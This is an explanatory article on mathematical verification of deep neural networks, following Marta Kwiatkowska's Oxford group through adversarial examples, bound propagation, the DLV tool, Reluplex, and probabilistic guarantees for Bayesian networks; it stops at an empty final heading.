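# Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks: The Work of Marta Kwiatkowska and Her Oxford Group

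## What does it mean to verify a neural network's decision?

Neural network verification seeks mathematical proofs about the outputs of trained neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts to fit examples. Because nobody writes its rules by hand, they can't be checked by reading. A typical result proves that the network assigns the same class to a particular image and to every other image within a stated distance of it. Marta Kwiatkowska's group at Oxford has worked on such proofs since 2016. They are useful because even a very small change to an image can alter a network's decision. In *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) changed one pixel in a dashboard-camera photograph of a red traffic light, and the network then classified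 the light as green with 90% confidence. Kwiatkowska was still showing this example in lectures in 2025.

That network had won the Nexar traffic light challenge, a public contest built on more than 18,000 dashboard images, with an accuracy above 90%. Wicker and colleagues ran an automated search on 1,000 of the images. Each image consists of 37,632 numbers (112 by 112 pixels, with three colour values per pixel), and the search changed the class by altering fewer than five of them on average, in about 0.3 seconds per image. The team then took the 500 images that the network did not already classify as green and got it to classify every one as green, altering 3.23 values on average, or roughly one pixel.

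Researchers call such an altered image an adversarial example if the network classifies the original correctly but misclassifies the slightly changed version. Wicker and colleagues concede that their traffic lights are "somewhat artificial", since a real car would also rely on other sensors. Kwiatkowska's *Are we safe in self-driving cars?* describes a related experiment in which an object detector classified a photograph of an Oxford traffic light as an oven after the team added 11 white pixels. This result is a little harder to dismiss because the detector still misclassified the altered picture when the team printed it and photographed the print from several angles and distances.

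### Testing and proof

Suppose an engineer wants to be sure that changing one pixel can never alter how a network classifies a particular Nexar image. The image has 12,544 pixels, and each can take about 16.8 million colours, so there are some 210 billion variants. Running them all through the network would be tedious but conceivable. If instead each of the image's 37,632 colour values can rise or fall by one brightness level or stay the same, the number of variants has almost 18,000 digits, even though no human would notice the changes. Testing can show that an adversarial example exists by finding one, but failing to find one doesn't prove that there are none, however long the test runs. High accuracy on ordinary photographs also gives little information about how the network classifies slightly altered versions of any one of them.

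Better search does not remove this asymmetry. Wicker and colleagues show that their search would amount to a proof if it covered every possibility in fine enough steps, on a network whose outputs cannot change too quickly. But they estimate that, for images of the size used in the ImageNet competition, there would be roughly 50,000 to the power of 100 states to explore.

A proof about a network must cover all the images in a region at once. Similarly, the proof that the square of a real number is never negative uses one argument for all real numbers instead of squaring them one by one.

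Kwiatkowska came to this problem from model checking, in which a program explores every possible execution of a model of a system. She points out in *Research Overview* that this, "unlike testing, amounts to a mathematical proof". She had led the development of PRISM, a model checker for systems with random behaviour. Work on PRISM began in 1998 (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2024, *PRISM*). It can calculate, for instance, the expected power use of a network of body-worn sensors in its first hour. She turned to neural networks in 2016.

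### A specification for something nobody can specify

Model checking starts from a specification, a precise statement of the property to be proved. An engineer can write one for a protocol or a pacemaker. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues identified the lack of a specification as the main difficulty with image classifiers. The correct class for a photograph is the one a person would assign to it. Nobody has a formula for human perception, which is largely why networks are trained to approximate it.

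Because no formula defines what a stop sign looks like, networks are usually assessed statistically, by measuring how often they err on images drawn from some distribution. Huang and colleagues wanted a guarantee about an individual decision instead. They assumed that around a given image lies a region in which every image would look the same to a human and so has the same true class. The network's decision should then be constant across that region. This property can be stated exactly, and one can try to prove it without defining a stop sign.

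The substitution leaves two gaps. First, the user chooses the region, and no verifier checks the assumption that a human would see no difference within it. Second, constancy is weaker than correctness. If the network misclassifies the original image, proving that its decision never changes nearby only shows that it is wrong throughout the region. The definition in *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) closes the second gap by requiring every input in the region to receive the central input's true label, which a person has supplied.

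A network is a function f that takes n numbers and returns m scores, one for each class. Each of its layers multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants, and passes every result through a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The network's decision is the class with the highest score.

A specification has two parts, a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. To verify the network against it is to prove:

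for every input x, if x satisfies the precondition, then f(x) satisfies the postcondition.

Local robustness is the special case in which the precondition describes a region around one given input x, and the postcondition demands the same class as x:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x′) = argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x).

Here fᵢ is the score of class i, argmax gives the class with the highest score, ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs, and ε is the radius of the region.

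A claim that a network is "robust" means little without a stated distance measure and radius. In a Nexar image with values scaled to run from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white and shifting every value by 0.01 are about equally large changes by Euclidean distance, at 1.73 and 1.94. Measured by the largest change to any single value, the first has size 1 and the second 0.01. A proof that covers all images within 0.02 of the original by this second measure would therefore cover the slight shift but not the one-pixel change to the traffic light.

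The maximum safe radius of an input is the distance from it to the nearest point that the network classifies differently. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, define it formally as the minimum distance over all adversarial examples. Testing can therefore give an upper bound on the radius, and a proof of local robustness gives a lower bound. For example, Wu and colleagues found a traffic sign whose class changed from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight" at Euclidean distance 0.88, so the maximum safe radius of that image is at most 0.88. It may be far less, because the search may have missed a closer example. Computing the exact value is intractable for networks of realistic size, so in practice researchers try to narrow the gap between the upper and lower bounds.

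### Bound propagation, worked by hand

How can a computer reason about infinitely many inputs at once? The 2017 paper used a search in small discrete steps. The commonest approach today is bound propagation: compute, layer by layer, limits within which all possible values of each neuron must lie. Kwiatkowska and Zhang illustrate it on a network with two inputs, two hidden layers and two outputs:

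z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂), z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)

y₁ = z₃, y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

The precondition is that x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1. The postcondition is y₁ ≥ y₂, which means the first class must score at least as high as the second everywhere on that square.

The crudest version tracks plain intervals. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so after ReLU both z₁ and z₂ lie between 0 and 2. Then z₁ + 3z₂, and therefore z₃, is at most 2 + 3·2 = 8. By the same arithmetic, z₄ is at most 4.

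But z₃ cannot reach 8. z₁ equals 2 only when both inputs are 1, while z₂ equals 2 only when the second input is −1. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for z₁ and z₂ depending on the same inputs, so it adds two worst cases that cannot happen together.

Linear bounds keep track of the inputs. Between −2 and 2 the graph of ReLU is a bent line, and a straight line drawn from its left end to its right end lies on or above it everywhere: ReLU(t) ≤ 1 + t/2. Applying this to the first layer gives

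z₁ ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 and z₂ ≤ 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2,

and therefore

z₁ + 3z₂ ≤ 4 + 2x₁ − x₂.

On the square, the right-hand side is largest at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, where it equals 7.

The true maximum is 6, and the network reaches it at that same corner, where z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 2. The remaining error of 1 comes from the straight line, which has height 1 at the corner even though x₁ + x₂ and its ReLU are both 0 there.

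| Method | Upper limit on y₁ | Lower limit on y₂ | Proves y₁ ≥ y₂? | Proves y₁ ≤ 6.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 8 | −20 | yes | no |
| Linear bounds | 7 | −17.4 | yes | no |
| Exact values | 6 | −16 | yes | yes |

For the postcondition y₁ ≥ y₂ the differences do not matter. As the output of a ReLU, y₁ is never negative, while y₂ is minus a sum of quantities that are never negative, so it is never positive. Even plain intervals capture this, and the proof goes through. (It goes through only because the specification permits ties. At x₁ = −1, x₂ = 0 both outputs are 0, and a specification with ">" in place of "≥" would be false.)

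### Sound and complete verifiers

For the last column of the table, suppose the specification requires that y₁ never exceed 6.5. The network meets it, since y₁ never exceeds 6. But a verifier that uses intervals can prove only that y₁ is at most 8, and one that uses linear bounds can prove only that it is at most 7, so both must return "unknown".

Both verifiers are nevertheless sound, meaning that they return "verified" only when the property holds. The limits they compute may be too wide but never too narrow. However, neither verifier is complete. A complete verifier, given enough time, always either proves the property or finds a real counterexample. The practical problem with an incomplete verifier is that "unknown" doesn't show whether the property holds. Both methods would have returned "unknown" for the specification y₁ ≤ 5, which is false, just as they did for y₁ ≤ 6.5, which is true.

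One remedy is to split the problem into cases, which Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe as branch and bound. The small network needs only one split. Where x₁ + x₂ is negative or zero, z₁ is 0, and z₃ is at most 6, three times the largest value of z₂. Where x₁ + x₂ is positive, z₁ equals x₁ + x₂ with no approximation error, and the linear bound on z₃ becomes 3 + 2.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, whose maximum over the square is also 6. Both maximums are below 6.5, which proves the property that the linear bounds could not prove without the split.

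The difficulty is the number of cases. A verifier has to split a ReLU into two cases only if its input can be either positive or negative in the region. That is true of three of the four hidden neurons here (the input to z₃ is never negative), so there are at most eight combinations to check. With k such neurons there can be 2ᵏ, and complete methods take exponential time in the worst case. Huang and colleagues mention a small network for handwritten digits that has 21,632 neurons in its first layer. If only 100 of those needed splitting, there could be more than 10³⁰ combinations.

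Practical tools therefore rely on bounds that are quick to compute, and split the problem where splitting helps most. In her Amsterdam lecture *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, Kwiatkowska (2025) rated methods based on such relaxations, which include linear bounds, as the best performers in the field's verification competition. She also listed loose bounds, scale and complex architectures among the open problems.

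## What did the 2017 paper guarantee, and on what assumptions?

Huang and colleagues searched the region in small steps, whereas bound propagation covers a whole region in one calculation. Their guarantee depends on whether the steps are small enough. They built the method into a tool called DLV (Deep Learning Verification) and presented it in 2017 at CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification.

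### How DLV searches a region

The search starts from an image, a layer of the network and a region in that layer. The region is a set of images in the input layer, or a set of activations (the neurons' values) in a hidden layer. DLV can choose the region automatically. It selects the neurons whose activations are furthest from the layer's average, because changing those seems most likely to change the class, and lets each of those activations rise or fall by a fixed amount.

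Each permitted step, called a manipulation, raises or lowers one or more of the selected values by a fixed amount, the span. With two values there are eight manipulations, since each value can go up, go down or stay the same, and at least one must change. DLV applies one manipulation, then another to the result, and continues until the chain leaves the region. The search must follow every such chain, and the boxes between successive points must cover the region. If the class never changes along any chain, the network counts as safe with respect to those manipulations.

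DLV then moves to the next layer and searches again with finer steps. The region in the deeper layer, mapped back, must cover the region in the layer before it. Each manipulation in the earlier layer must also correspond to a sequence of smaller manipulations in the deeper one. DLV finds region sizes and spans that meet these conditions using Z3, a program that checks whether logical and arithmetic constraints have a solution.

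A class change in a hidden layer is a real counterexample only if some image produces those activations. DLV therefore works backwards to the input one layer at a time, using Z3 to invert piecewise linear layers such as ReLU layers. It discards activations that no image can produce, so each remaining counterexample is an image that a person can inspect.

### What the theorems establish

By Theorem 1, if every point in a region has the same class, no choice of manipulations will reveal a class change. A class change found in the input region therefore proves that the network is not safe there, whatever the step size.

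According to Theorem 2, finding no class change proves that the region contains none, provided that the manipulations are minimal. A manipulation is minimal if no finer step inside it would land on a class that differs from the classes at both ends. Suppose a network assigns class A at 0 and 1 along some line, but class B between 0.4 and 0.6. A single step from 0 to 1 misses B, so it is not minimal.

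For digital images, manipulations are minimal if each changes one pixel by one brightness level, because pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255 and no image lies between two that differ by a single level. A search using these steps cannot miss anything, but Huang and colleagues call it "exhaustive, albeit impractical". For larger steps, they say it is generally intractable to determine whether a set of manipulations is minimal, because deep networks are so large. Going deeper into the network makes the steps finer but does not prove that they are fine enough.

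The paper calls the layer-by-layer analysis sound, meaning that any class change the search finds is real. It also calls the analysis complete if the manipulations are minimal, meaning that the search then misses no class changes. Soundness in today's sense is close to what the paper calls completeness. By that standard, DLV is sound only when its manipulations are minimal, and it has no practical way to check this.

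### A class change between nine points

Huang and colleagues include an example in which the search is at first misleading. They trained a small network, with two inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons, to decide whether a point lies above or below a curve, and its accuracy was over 99%. They took a square region extending 1.0 in each direction from the point (3.59, 1.11) and also set the span to 1.0. The search therefore visits nine points, with first coordinates 2.59, 3.59 and 4.59 and second coordinates 0.11, 1.11 and 2.11.

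The network puts all nine in the same class, so it is safe with respect to these manipulations, even though the class changes elsewhere in the square.

DLV then moved to the first hidden layer, selected two of its 20 neurons and let their activations vary by 3.6 and 3.52. When mapped back to the square, the new steps landed on points between the original nine, and one of these new points had the other class. Refinement worked in this case, but the method does not guarantee that it always will. If the stretch with the other class had been narrower, the finer steps might have missed it too.

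### Experiments on images

The experiments ran on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. One network, with 600,810 parameters, classified MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with over 99% accuracy. DLV began in the first hidden layer, where it could change at most 150 of the 21,632 activations, each by 1 up or down. For most digits, it could change the class by altering at most 100 activations, and for some it needed fewer than 30. When the limit was 40, DLV worked through every layer to the output and reported the images safe.

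The verdict depends on that limit. For one image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, DLV reported safety at every setting from 25 to 125 activations. At 145, the network classified an altered version of the image as a truck.

The largest network was VGG16, which has 138 million parameters and had competed in the 2014 ImageNet contest. DLV started in its second layer, which has about 3.2 million activations. After 6,346 changes, the network classified one street sign as a bird house. DLV reported another street sign safe for 20,000 selected activations, or 0.6% of the layer.

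Huang and colleagues also compared DLV with two established attacks on 500 MNIST images. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts all the pixels at once, each in the direction that increases the network's error. The Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA) changes only the pixels that most influence the output. The distances below appear to be averages per pixel, so they are comparable only with one another.

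| Method | Setting | Images whose class changed | Average Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | shift of 0.1 | 17.5% | 0.08 |
| FGSM | shift of 0.4 | 97.2% | 0.32 |
| DLV | up to 75 activations | 52.3% | 0.19 |
| DLV | up to 150 activations | 79% | 0.22 |
| DLV | up to 450 activations | 98% | 0.27 |
| JSMA | parameter θ = 0.4 | 99% | 0.11 |

As an attack, JSMA did better than DLV: it succeeded slightly more often, at less than half the distance. The figures also suggest how little a failed search can mean. With 75 activations, DLV found no class change for 47.7% of the images, but JSMA changed the class of 99%. Nearly half of the images therefore had adversarial examples that DLV's search did not reach. (DLV followed only one path through the features in this test, so its failures were not meant as proofs.)

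### What "safe" covers

When DLV reports that an image is safe, the result covers only the activations it selected, within the chosen range and at the chosen step size. In the image experiments, the range was one step in each direction, so each selected activation in the first layer searched took only its original value and the values one step above and below. The result doesn't cover the values in between unless the steps are minimal, and it doesn't cover the activations that DLV did not select.

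Even this set is too large to search in full. With three values each, 150 activations have about 4 × 10⁷¹ combinations. DLV divides the activations into groups of five, called features in the paper, and manipulates the groups one by one on the assumption that they are independent. This leaves 30 groups with 3⁵ = 243 combinations each, or 7,290 in total. But if a class change requires particular alterations in two groups at once, this search can miss it.

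The link between layers is also approximate. When Huang and colleagues required the deeper steps to reproduce each earlier manipulation exactly, the spans became so small that the search took too long. They therefore introduced a precision parameter, which allows the deeper steps to miss their target as long as the target lies in the box between two successive points no further apart than this parameter. They set it to 0.1 in the two-dimensional example and to 1.0 for the image networks, where the initial span was also 1.0.

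The verdict is also hard to translate into a statement about pictures. The MNIST, CIFAR-10 and VGG16 searches began in a hidden layer, so their regions are ranges of activations. The assumption that a human would see no difference within the region is hard to apply there, because people judge pictures, not activations. A user can't learn from these runs whether the class stays the same under a change of 0.01 in every pixel.

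The paper is frank about cost. Verification, its authors conclude, is "exponential in the number of features" and prohibitively complex for larger images.

### Reluplex: exact proofs for smaller networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), presented at the same conference, describes a method that leaves no gaps between points. It encodes the whole network exactly, representing each ReLU by an input variable and an output variable, with the condition that the output equals max(0, input). The solver extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints. It starts with values that may break some of the ReLU conditions, then repairs the broken conditions one at a time. It splits the problem into cases only after repairing the same ReLU five times. After splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, the solver could often settle the rest without further splits.

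Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had five inputs and 300 ReLUs. They proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in specified encounters with another aircraft directly ahead. They also found an input for which one network's advice was inconsistent with the lookup table that the network was meant to replace. Finally, they proved local robustness around individual inputs, which took about four hours in the slowest case.

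Katz and colleagues objected that a DLV verdict holds only if the finite sets of points correctly represent the infinite regions. Huang and colleagues replied that Reluplex might not scale, since their MNIST network had 630,016 ReLUs, some 2,000 times as many as an aircraft network. They added that the benefits of handling continuous regions directly were "not yet clear". Their own two-dimensional example suggests otherwise, because the class change lay between the points of the first search. But their objection about scale was fair in 2017. Researchers have continued to develop the exact approach, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a framework for convolutional networks, which are common in image classification.

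Reluplex also had a gap, because it computed with rounded numbers to save time, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee soundness. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) cites another team that had found several false positives from Reluplex and suspected that rounding caused them.

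### How fine a grid is fine enough?

The Oxford group returned to the problem of minimality in 2018. Wu and colleagues showed that a finite grid of points can settle the matter if one knows how fast the network's outputs can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its value never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs:

|g(x′) − g(x)| ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖.

Here g is the classification margin, the network's confidence in its chosen class minus its confidence in the runner-up. The margin reaches zero where the class changes. Most common layers, including ReLU and convolutional layers, have a finite Lipschitz constant, so the image networks in these experiments all have one too, but finding a good value for it is difficult.

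Suppose that the constant is 10 and that every point in the region lies within 0.01 of some grid point. The margin can then fall by at most 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 between a grid point and any point within that distance. If the margin exceeds 0.1 at every grid point, it stays positive throughout the region, so the class cannot change there. The user no longer has to assume that the steps are minimal, because the constant and the margins prove that the steps are small enough.

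Wu and colleagues state their theorem as an error bound. If the margins are large enough at every grid point, the distance to the nearest adversarial example on the grid exceeds the maximum safe radius by at most half the diagonal of a grid cell. The margin is zero at a class boundary, so a grid point within 0.01 of the boundary has a margin of at most 0.1 and does not meet this condition. Apart from exact ties, the condition can hold only in a region where the class does not change. The grid is therefore more useful for proving a region safe than for locating the nearest adversarial example outside it.

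The grid also grows very quickly with the number of inputs. If each input can vary by 0.1 in either direction and the 0.01 is measured by Euclidean distance, 225 grid points are enough for two inputs. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the grid needs 281 values per pixel, so the number of grid points has 1,920 digits.

### The two-player game

There are too many points to check them all, so Wu and colleagues treat the search as a game and compute bounds that approach the answer from above and below. Player I selects a feature, here a group of pixels. Player II then changes one value within it by a fixed step. They take turns until the class changes or the image leaves the region, and the score is the final image's distance from the original. To find the maximum safe radius, both players try to minimize this distance.

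Monte Carlo tree search finds the upper bound by simulating many partly random games, returning most often to the promising moves. The bound is the distance to the closest adversarial example it finds.

For the lower bound, the team uses A\*, a search algorithm that always continues from the position with the lowest sum of distance already covered and estimated distance still to go. The estimate must never be too high, and the Lipschitz constant provides one that meets this requirement. If an image has a margin of 0.5 and the constant is 10, the nearest class change is at least 0.05 away. Once A\* has examined every grid image up to some distance without finding a class change, that distance becomes the new lower bound for the grid. Extending the result to the images between grid points requires the Lipschitz condition.

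Both bounds improve as the computation runs, and a user can stop it at any time, but the bounds can still be far apart. For an MNIST image of a 4, Wu and colleagues report an upper bound of 2.84 and a lower bound of 0.012 after a few iterations. The upper bound is about the distance covered by turning eight pixels from black to white, and the lower bound is about the distance covered by changing one pixel by three brightness levels out of 255. Each round of A\* took minutes at first and hours later. When the team fixed the amount of computation and allowed changes to more of the image, the gap between the bounds widened.

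In a second version of the game, the players compete, with Player I choosing features that make an adversarial example hard to reach. This tests whether some part of the image is robust even if the whole is not. For a CIFAR-10 picture of a ship, the bounds showed that at least one feature was robust at distance 0.48 and that no feature was robust beyond 1.75.

Wu and colleagues assume that a Lipschitz constant is available and refer to other tools for computing it, including some that use linear bounds. A loose constant is easy to obtain and the guarantee remains valid, but the search takes much more computation. Suppose the true constant is 10 and the best proven value is 100. The image with a margin of 0.5 is then provably safe only to a distance of 0.005. A spacing that leaves every point within 0.01 of a grid point would require margins above 1, which is impossible because confidences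 lie between 0 and 1. Restoring the original threshold of 0.1 requires a spacing ten times finer, which multiplies the number of grid points by about 100 for two inputs and by about 10⁷⁸⁴ for an MNIST image.

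## What do the later probabilistic and Bayesian guarantees say?

A single adversarial example anywhere in the region refutes the guarantees described so far. Since 2019 Kwiatkowska's group has also worked on guarantees that include a number between 0 and 1, which can be a share of the inputs, a probability over the network's weights, or a level of confidence in an estimate.

A network with one input x and one weight w illustrates the difference. It computes f(x) = wx, where x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the specification requires an output of at least 0.72.

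### A share, a probability and a confidence level

Suppose first that the weight is fixed at 0.75. The output reaches 0.72 only where x is at least 0.96, so the specification fails, but it holds on 70% of the region. For a region R and a set S of allowed outputs, this share is

volume of {x in R : f(x) in S} ÷ volume of R.

The set in the numerator is the preimage of S within the region. Computing it exactly is intractable for large networks, so Kwiatkowska and her colleagues approximate it with a set that lies inside it. Suppose the specification is f(x) ≥ 0, and bound propagation yields a linear function that never exceeds f. Wherever the linear function is at least 0, f must be too. The inputs that satisfy such linear constraints form a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose volume a program can calculate. Splitting the region and repeating the calculation on each part produces more polytopes,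 which together fill more of the preimage. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska published the method in 2024, and a framework called PREMAP also computes an approximation that contains the preimage.

The resulting lower limit on the share of the region where the specification holds is proved. It is useful when ordinary verification fails because it can help distinguish a specification that holds on 99% of a region from one that holds on 5%. It gives little protection against an attacker, who can pick an input from the remaining 1%.

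Now let the weight be random, with a normal distribution of mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. For a positive weight the lowest output on the region is 0.9w, so the specification holds on the whole region exactly when w is at least 0.8. This has probability 0.977. In general, the quantity is

P(for every x in R, f_w(x) in S),

where f_w is the network with weights w. The inputs are not random here. With probability 0.977, a randomly drawn network has no bad input anywhere in the region.

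One can also estimate this probability p by sampling, as Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) did in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*. They draw weights at random, run an ordinary verifier on each resulting network, and use the results to compute an estimate p̂. The guarantee is

P(|p̂ − p| > θ) ≤ γ.

They set both θ and γ to 0.075, so the estimate is within 7.5 percentage points of the true value with at least 92.5% confidence. This takes at most 292 sampled networks, whatever their size. If 285 of the 292 passed, the estimate would be 0.976, and the true value would be above 0.90 with at least 92.5% confidence.

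The method needs up to 292 verification runs for each image. Because their verifier scaled poorly, Cardelli and colleagues let only one small patch of each digit vary. For traffic signs and the full set of MNIST digits, they replaced the verifier with known attacks, so those estimates measure only how often those particular attacks succeed.

### Robust networks and robust decisions

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. Training starts from a prior p(w), a distribution chosen before seeing the data D, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

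p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w).

The result is the posterior, which favours weights that explain the data well and that the prior did not rule out. Nobody can compute it exactly for a realistic network, so practitioners approximate it. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution, usually a normal distribution with independent weights. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws a finite set of weight samples. Monte Carlo dropout switches weights off at random.

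When w comes from the posterior, the probability in the one-weight example is the network's probabilistic robustness. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, distinguish it from decision robustness. A Bayesian classifier normally averages the class probabilities over the posterior and picks the class with the highest average. Decision robustness requires that this one decision meet the specification throughout the region:

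for every x in R, argmaxᵢ E[pᵢ(x, w)] is an allowed class,

where pᵢ(x, w) is the probability that the network with weights w gives to class i, and E is the average over the posterior.

Neither property implies the other. In the one-weight example, the average output is x, which never falls below 0.9, so it is safe even though 2.3% of the networks are not. Conversely, suppose that 60% of the networks give the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.55, and the other 40% give it 0.10. Most of the networks are right, but the average probability is 0.37, so the decision based on it is wrong.

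### Adding up boxes of weights

Sampling leaves some chance that the estimate is wrong. In *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) describe a way to prove a lower bound on probabilistic robustness instead. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw a set of weights from the posterior.
2. Build a box around it by letting each weight vary by a fixed multiple of its spread.
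3. Propagate the input region and the weight box through the network together, which gives limits on the output of every network in the box for every input in the region.
4. Keep the box if those limits satisfy the specification, and discard it otherwise.
5. Repeat, then add up the posterior probability of the boxes kept, counting any overlap once.

Step 3 differs from ordinary bound propagation because the weights can vary as well as the neuron values. The smallest and largest products of a weight and a neuron's value always occur at endpoints of their two intervals, so checking four combinations is enough.

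In the one-weight example, suppose the algorithm draws w = 1 and builds the box from 0.8 to 1.2. The lowest output is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the box is safe, and it contains 95.4% of the posterior. This proves that the probabilistic robustness is at least 0.954, while the true value is 0.977. If the algorithm then draws 1.1, the box from 0.9 to 1.3 is also safe, and the two boxes together raise the bound to 0.976. If it draws 0.95, the box from 0.75 to 1.15 includes some unsafe weights, so the algorithm discards the whole box, even though most of the weights in it are safe.

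The 2023 paper adds an upper bound on probabilistic robustness. An attack looks for one bad input, and bound propagation then checks whether every network in a box of weights fails on it. At x = 0.9, every weight between 0.6 and 0.79 gives an output below 0.72. That box contains 1.8% of the posterior, so the probabilistic robustness is at most 0.982.

Decision robustness doesn't require any box to be safe. Wicker and colleagues multiply each box's posterior probability by the lowest probability that any network in the box assigns to the correct class anywhere in the region, then add the results. Weights outside the boxes contribute zero. If the boxes hold 95% of the posterior and every network in them assigns the correct class a probability of at least 0.8 throughout the region, the average probability of that class is at least 0.76 throughout the region.

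### Why size hurts

With 100 independent weights, a box that extends two standard deviations either side of each weight's mean contains 0.9545¹⁰⁰ of the posterior, which is under 1%. Even if every network in the box is safe, the resulting lower bound on the probability of safety is almost useless. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) give a similar example in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, with 1,000 weights and boxes of three standard deviations, where a single box cannot certify even 8%. Adding boxes does not solve the problem, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of weights.

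Wider boxes help because they contain more of the posterior. At four standard deviations, a box over 100 weights contains 99.4% of it. But a wider box also includes more varied networks, which loosens the propagated limits and makes the check in step 4 more likely to fail. The method works best when the posterior is so narrow that even a box many standard deviations wide barely changes the network. The MNIST networks in the 2020 paper were like this, with standard deviations of about 0.00001 according to Batten and colleagues. Such a posterior is close to a single fixed network, so the guarantee accounts for little uncertainty.

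Batten and colleagues improve the search by starting with a small box and enlarging it until the check fails. One version also uses the network's gradient to extend the box in directions that should not reduce safety. In the one-weight example, raising w can only raise the output, so the box could grow from 0.8 to 1.4 and certify 0.977 by itself. Batten and colleagues report bounds up to 40% tighter than those of the 2020 method.

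They also found an error in the code behind the 2020 results. The correct calculation multiplies across the weights within each box and then adds up the boxes. The code combined the intervals for each weight first and multiplied afterwards. Suppose there are two weights, and one box covers the lower half of both distributions while another covers the upper half of both. Each box contains a quarter of the posterior, so the total is one half. The code would have merged the intervals into each weight's whole range and returned 1, counting combinations that lie in neither box. Two experts who reviewed the code at the team's request, without being told of a possible error, independently found the same mistake.

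The 2020 theorem is unaffected, but the published bounds were too high. Wicker and colleagues had reported that for a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, their bound came within 5% of an estimate from sampling. With the corrected code, the mean certified probability for that architecture is 22%. The table shows some of the corrected MNIST results, calculated with the same computing budget for each method. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.05.

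| Hidden layers | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Change per pixel covered by the certificate | Mean certified probability, 2020 method | Mean certified probability, gradient-guided boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 128 | 96% | 40% | 0.025 | 26.0% | 58.4% |
| 1 of 512 | 94% | 36% | 0.025 | 10.0% | 37.3% |
| 2 of 512 | 82% | 2% | 0.001 | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| 2 of 1,024 | 68% | 0% | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
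| 2 of 50 (wider posterior) | 96% | 70% | 0.01 | 58.6% | 71.8% |

The network with two layers of 1,024 neurons has about 1.9 million weights, and neither method certified anything on it. The 2020 paper had claimed certificates for networks with millions of parameters.

### Collision avoidance and traffic signs

In the largest experiments, reported in the 2023 paper, Wicker and colleagues trained 40 Bayesian networks, each with about 5,000 parameters, to advise an aircraft which way to turn when another approaches. They divided the space of possible encounters into 1.8 million small boxes and computed an upper and a lower bound on probabilistic robustness for each. Computing both bounds for a box took 0.54 seconds on average. They reported that 74% of the boxes were certified safe (probability above 0.98) and 21% unsafe (probability below 0.05). Since the system's accuracy was 92%, they concluded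 that roughly 18% of its decisions were correct but not robust.

For traffic signs, they used a convolutional network with 471,000 parameters that distinguished a 50 km/h speed limit from a construction warning. The certificates covered changes of up to 2/255 in every colour value. For one speed-limit sign, the reported lower bound on the averaged probability of the correct class was 0.81, which would rule out any adversarial example in that region. For a nonsense sign, no class's probability could exceed 0.75 anywhere in the region, so they certified the network as "uncertain" there. This kind of specification is useful because a system could hand such cases to a person.

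An ordinary Bayesian neural network reached 98% accuracy, but the team could not certify any of its results on the test images. With training designed to promote robustness, they certified 53.8% of 250 test images, but accuracy fell to 72%. They acknowledged that this was too low for deployment.

The reported bounds of 0.98 and 0.81 also do not follow from the settings the team describes. The team reports using five boxes of 2.5 standard deviations for collision avoidance and three boxes of 3 standard deviations for traffic signs. By the paper's own formula, a box of the stated width contains at most about 10⁻²⁷ of the posterior over 5,000 independent weights, and about 10⁻⁵⁵³ over 471,000. A lower bound cannot exceed the total probability of the boxes, so either the settings or the calculation must have differed from the description. The error that Batten and colleagues identified was in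 the code for the 2020 paper, and it is unclear whether a similar one affected the later results. Until someone recomputes the bounds, they are weak evidence about how far the method scales.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo avoids this difficulty because it represents the posterior by a finite set of networks. Each box shrinks to a single point with a known share of the probability, so the task becomes verifying a set of ordinary networks, and the guarantee covers only that set. In her 2025 lecture, Kwiatkowska also showed certificates for small medical images and summed up the state of the method as "limited scalability, more progress needed".

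### The worst quarter of cases

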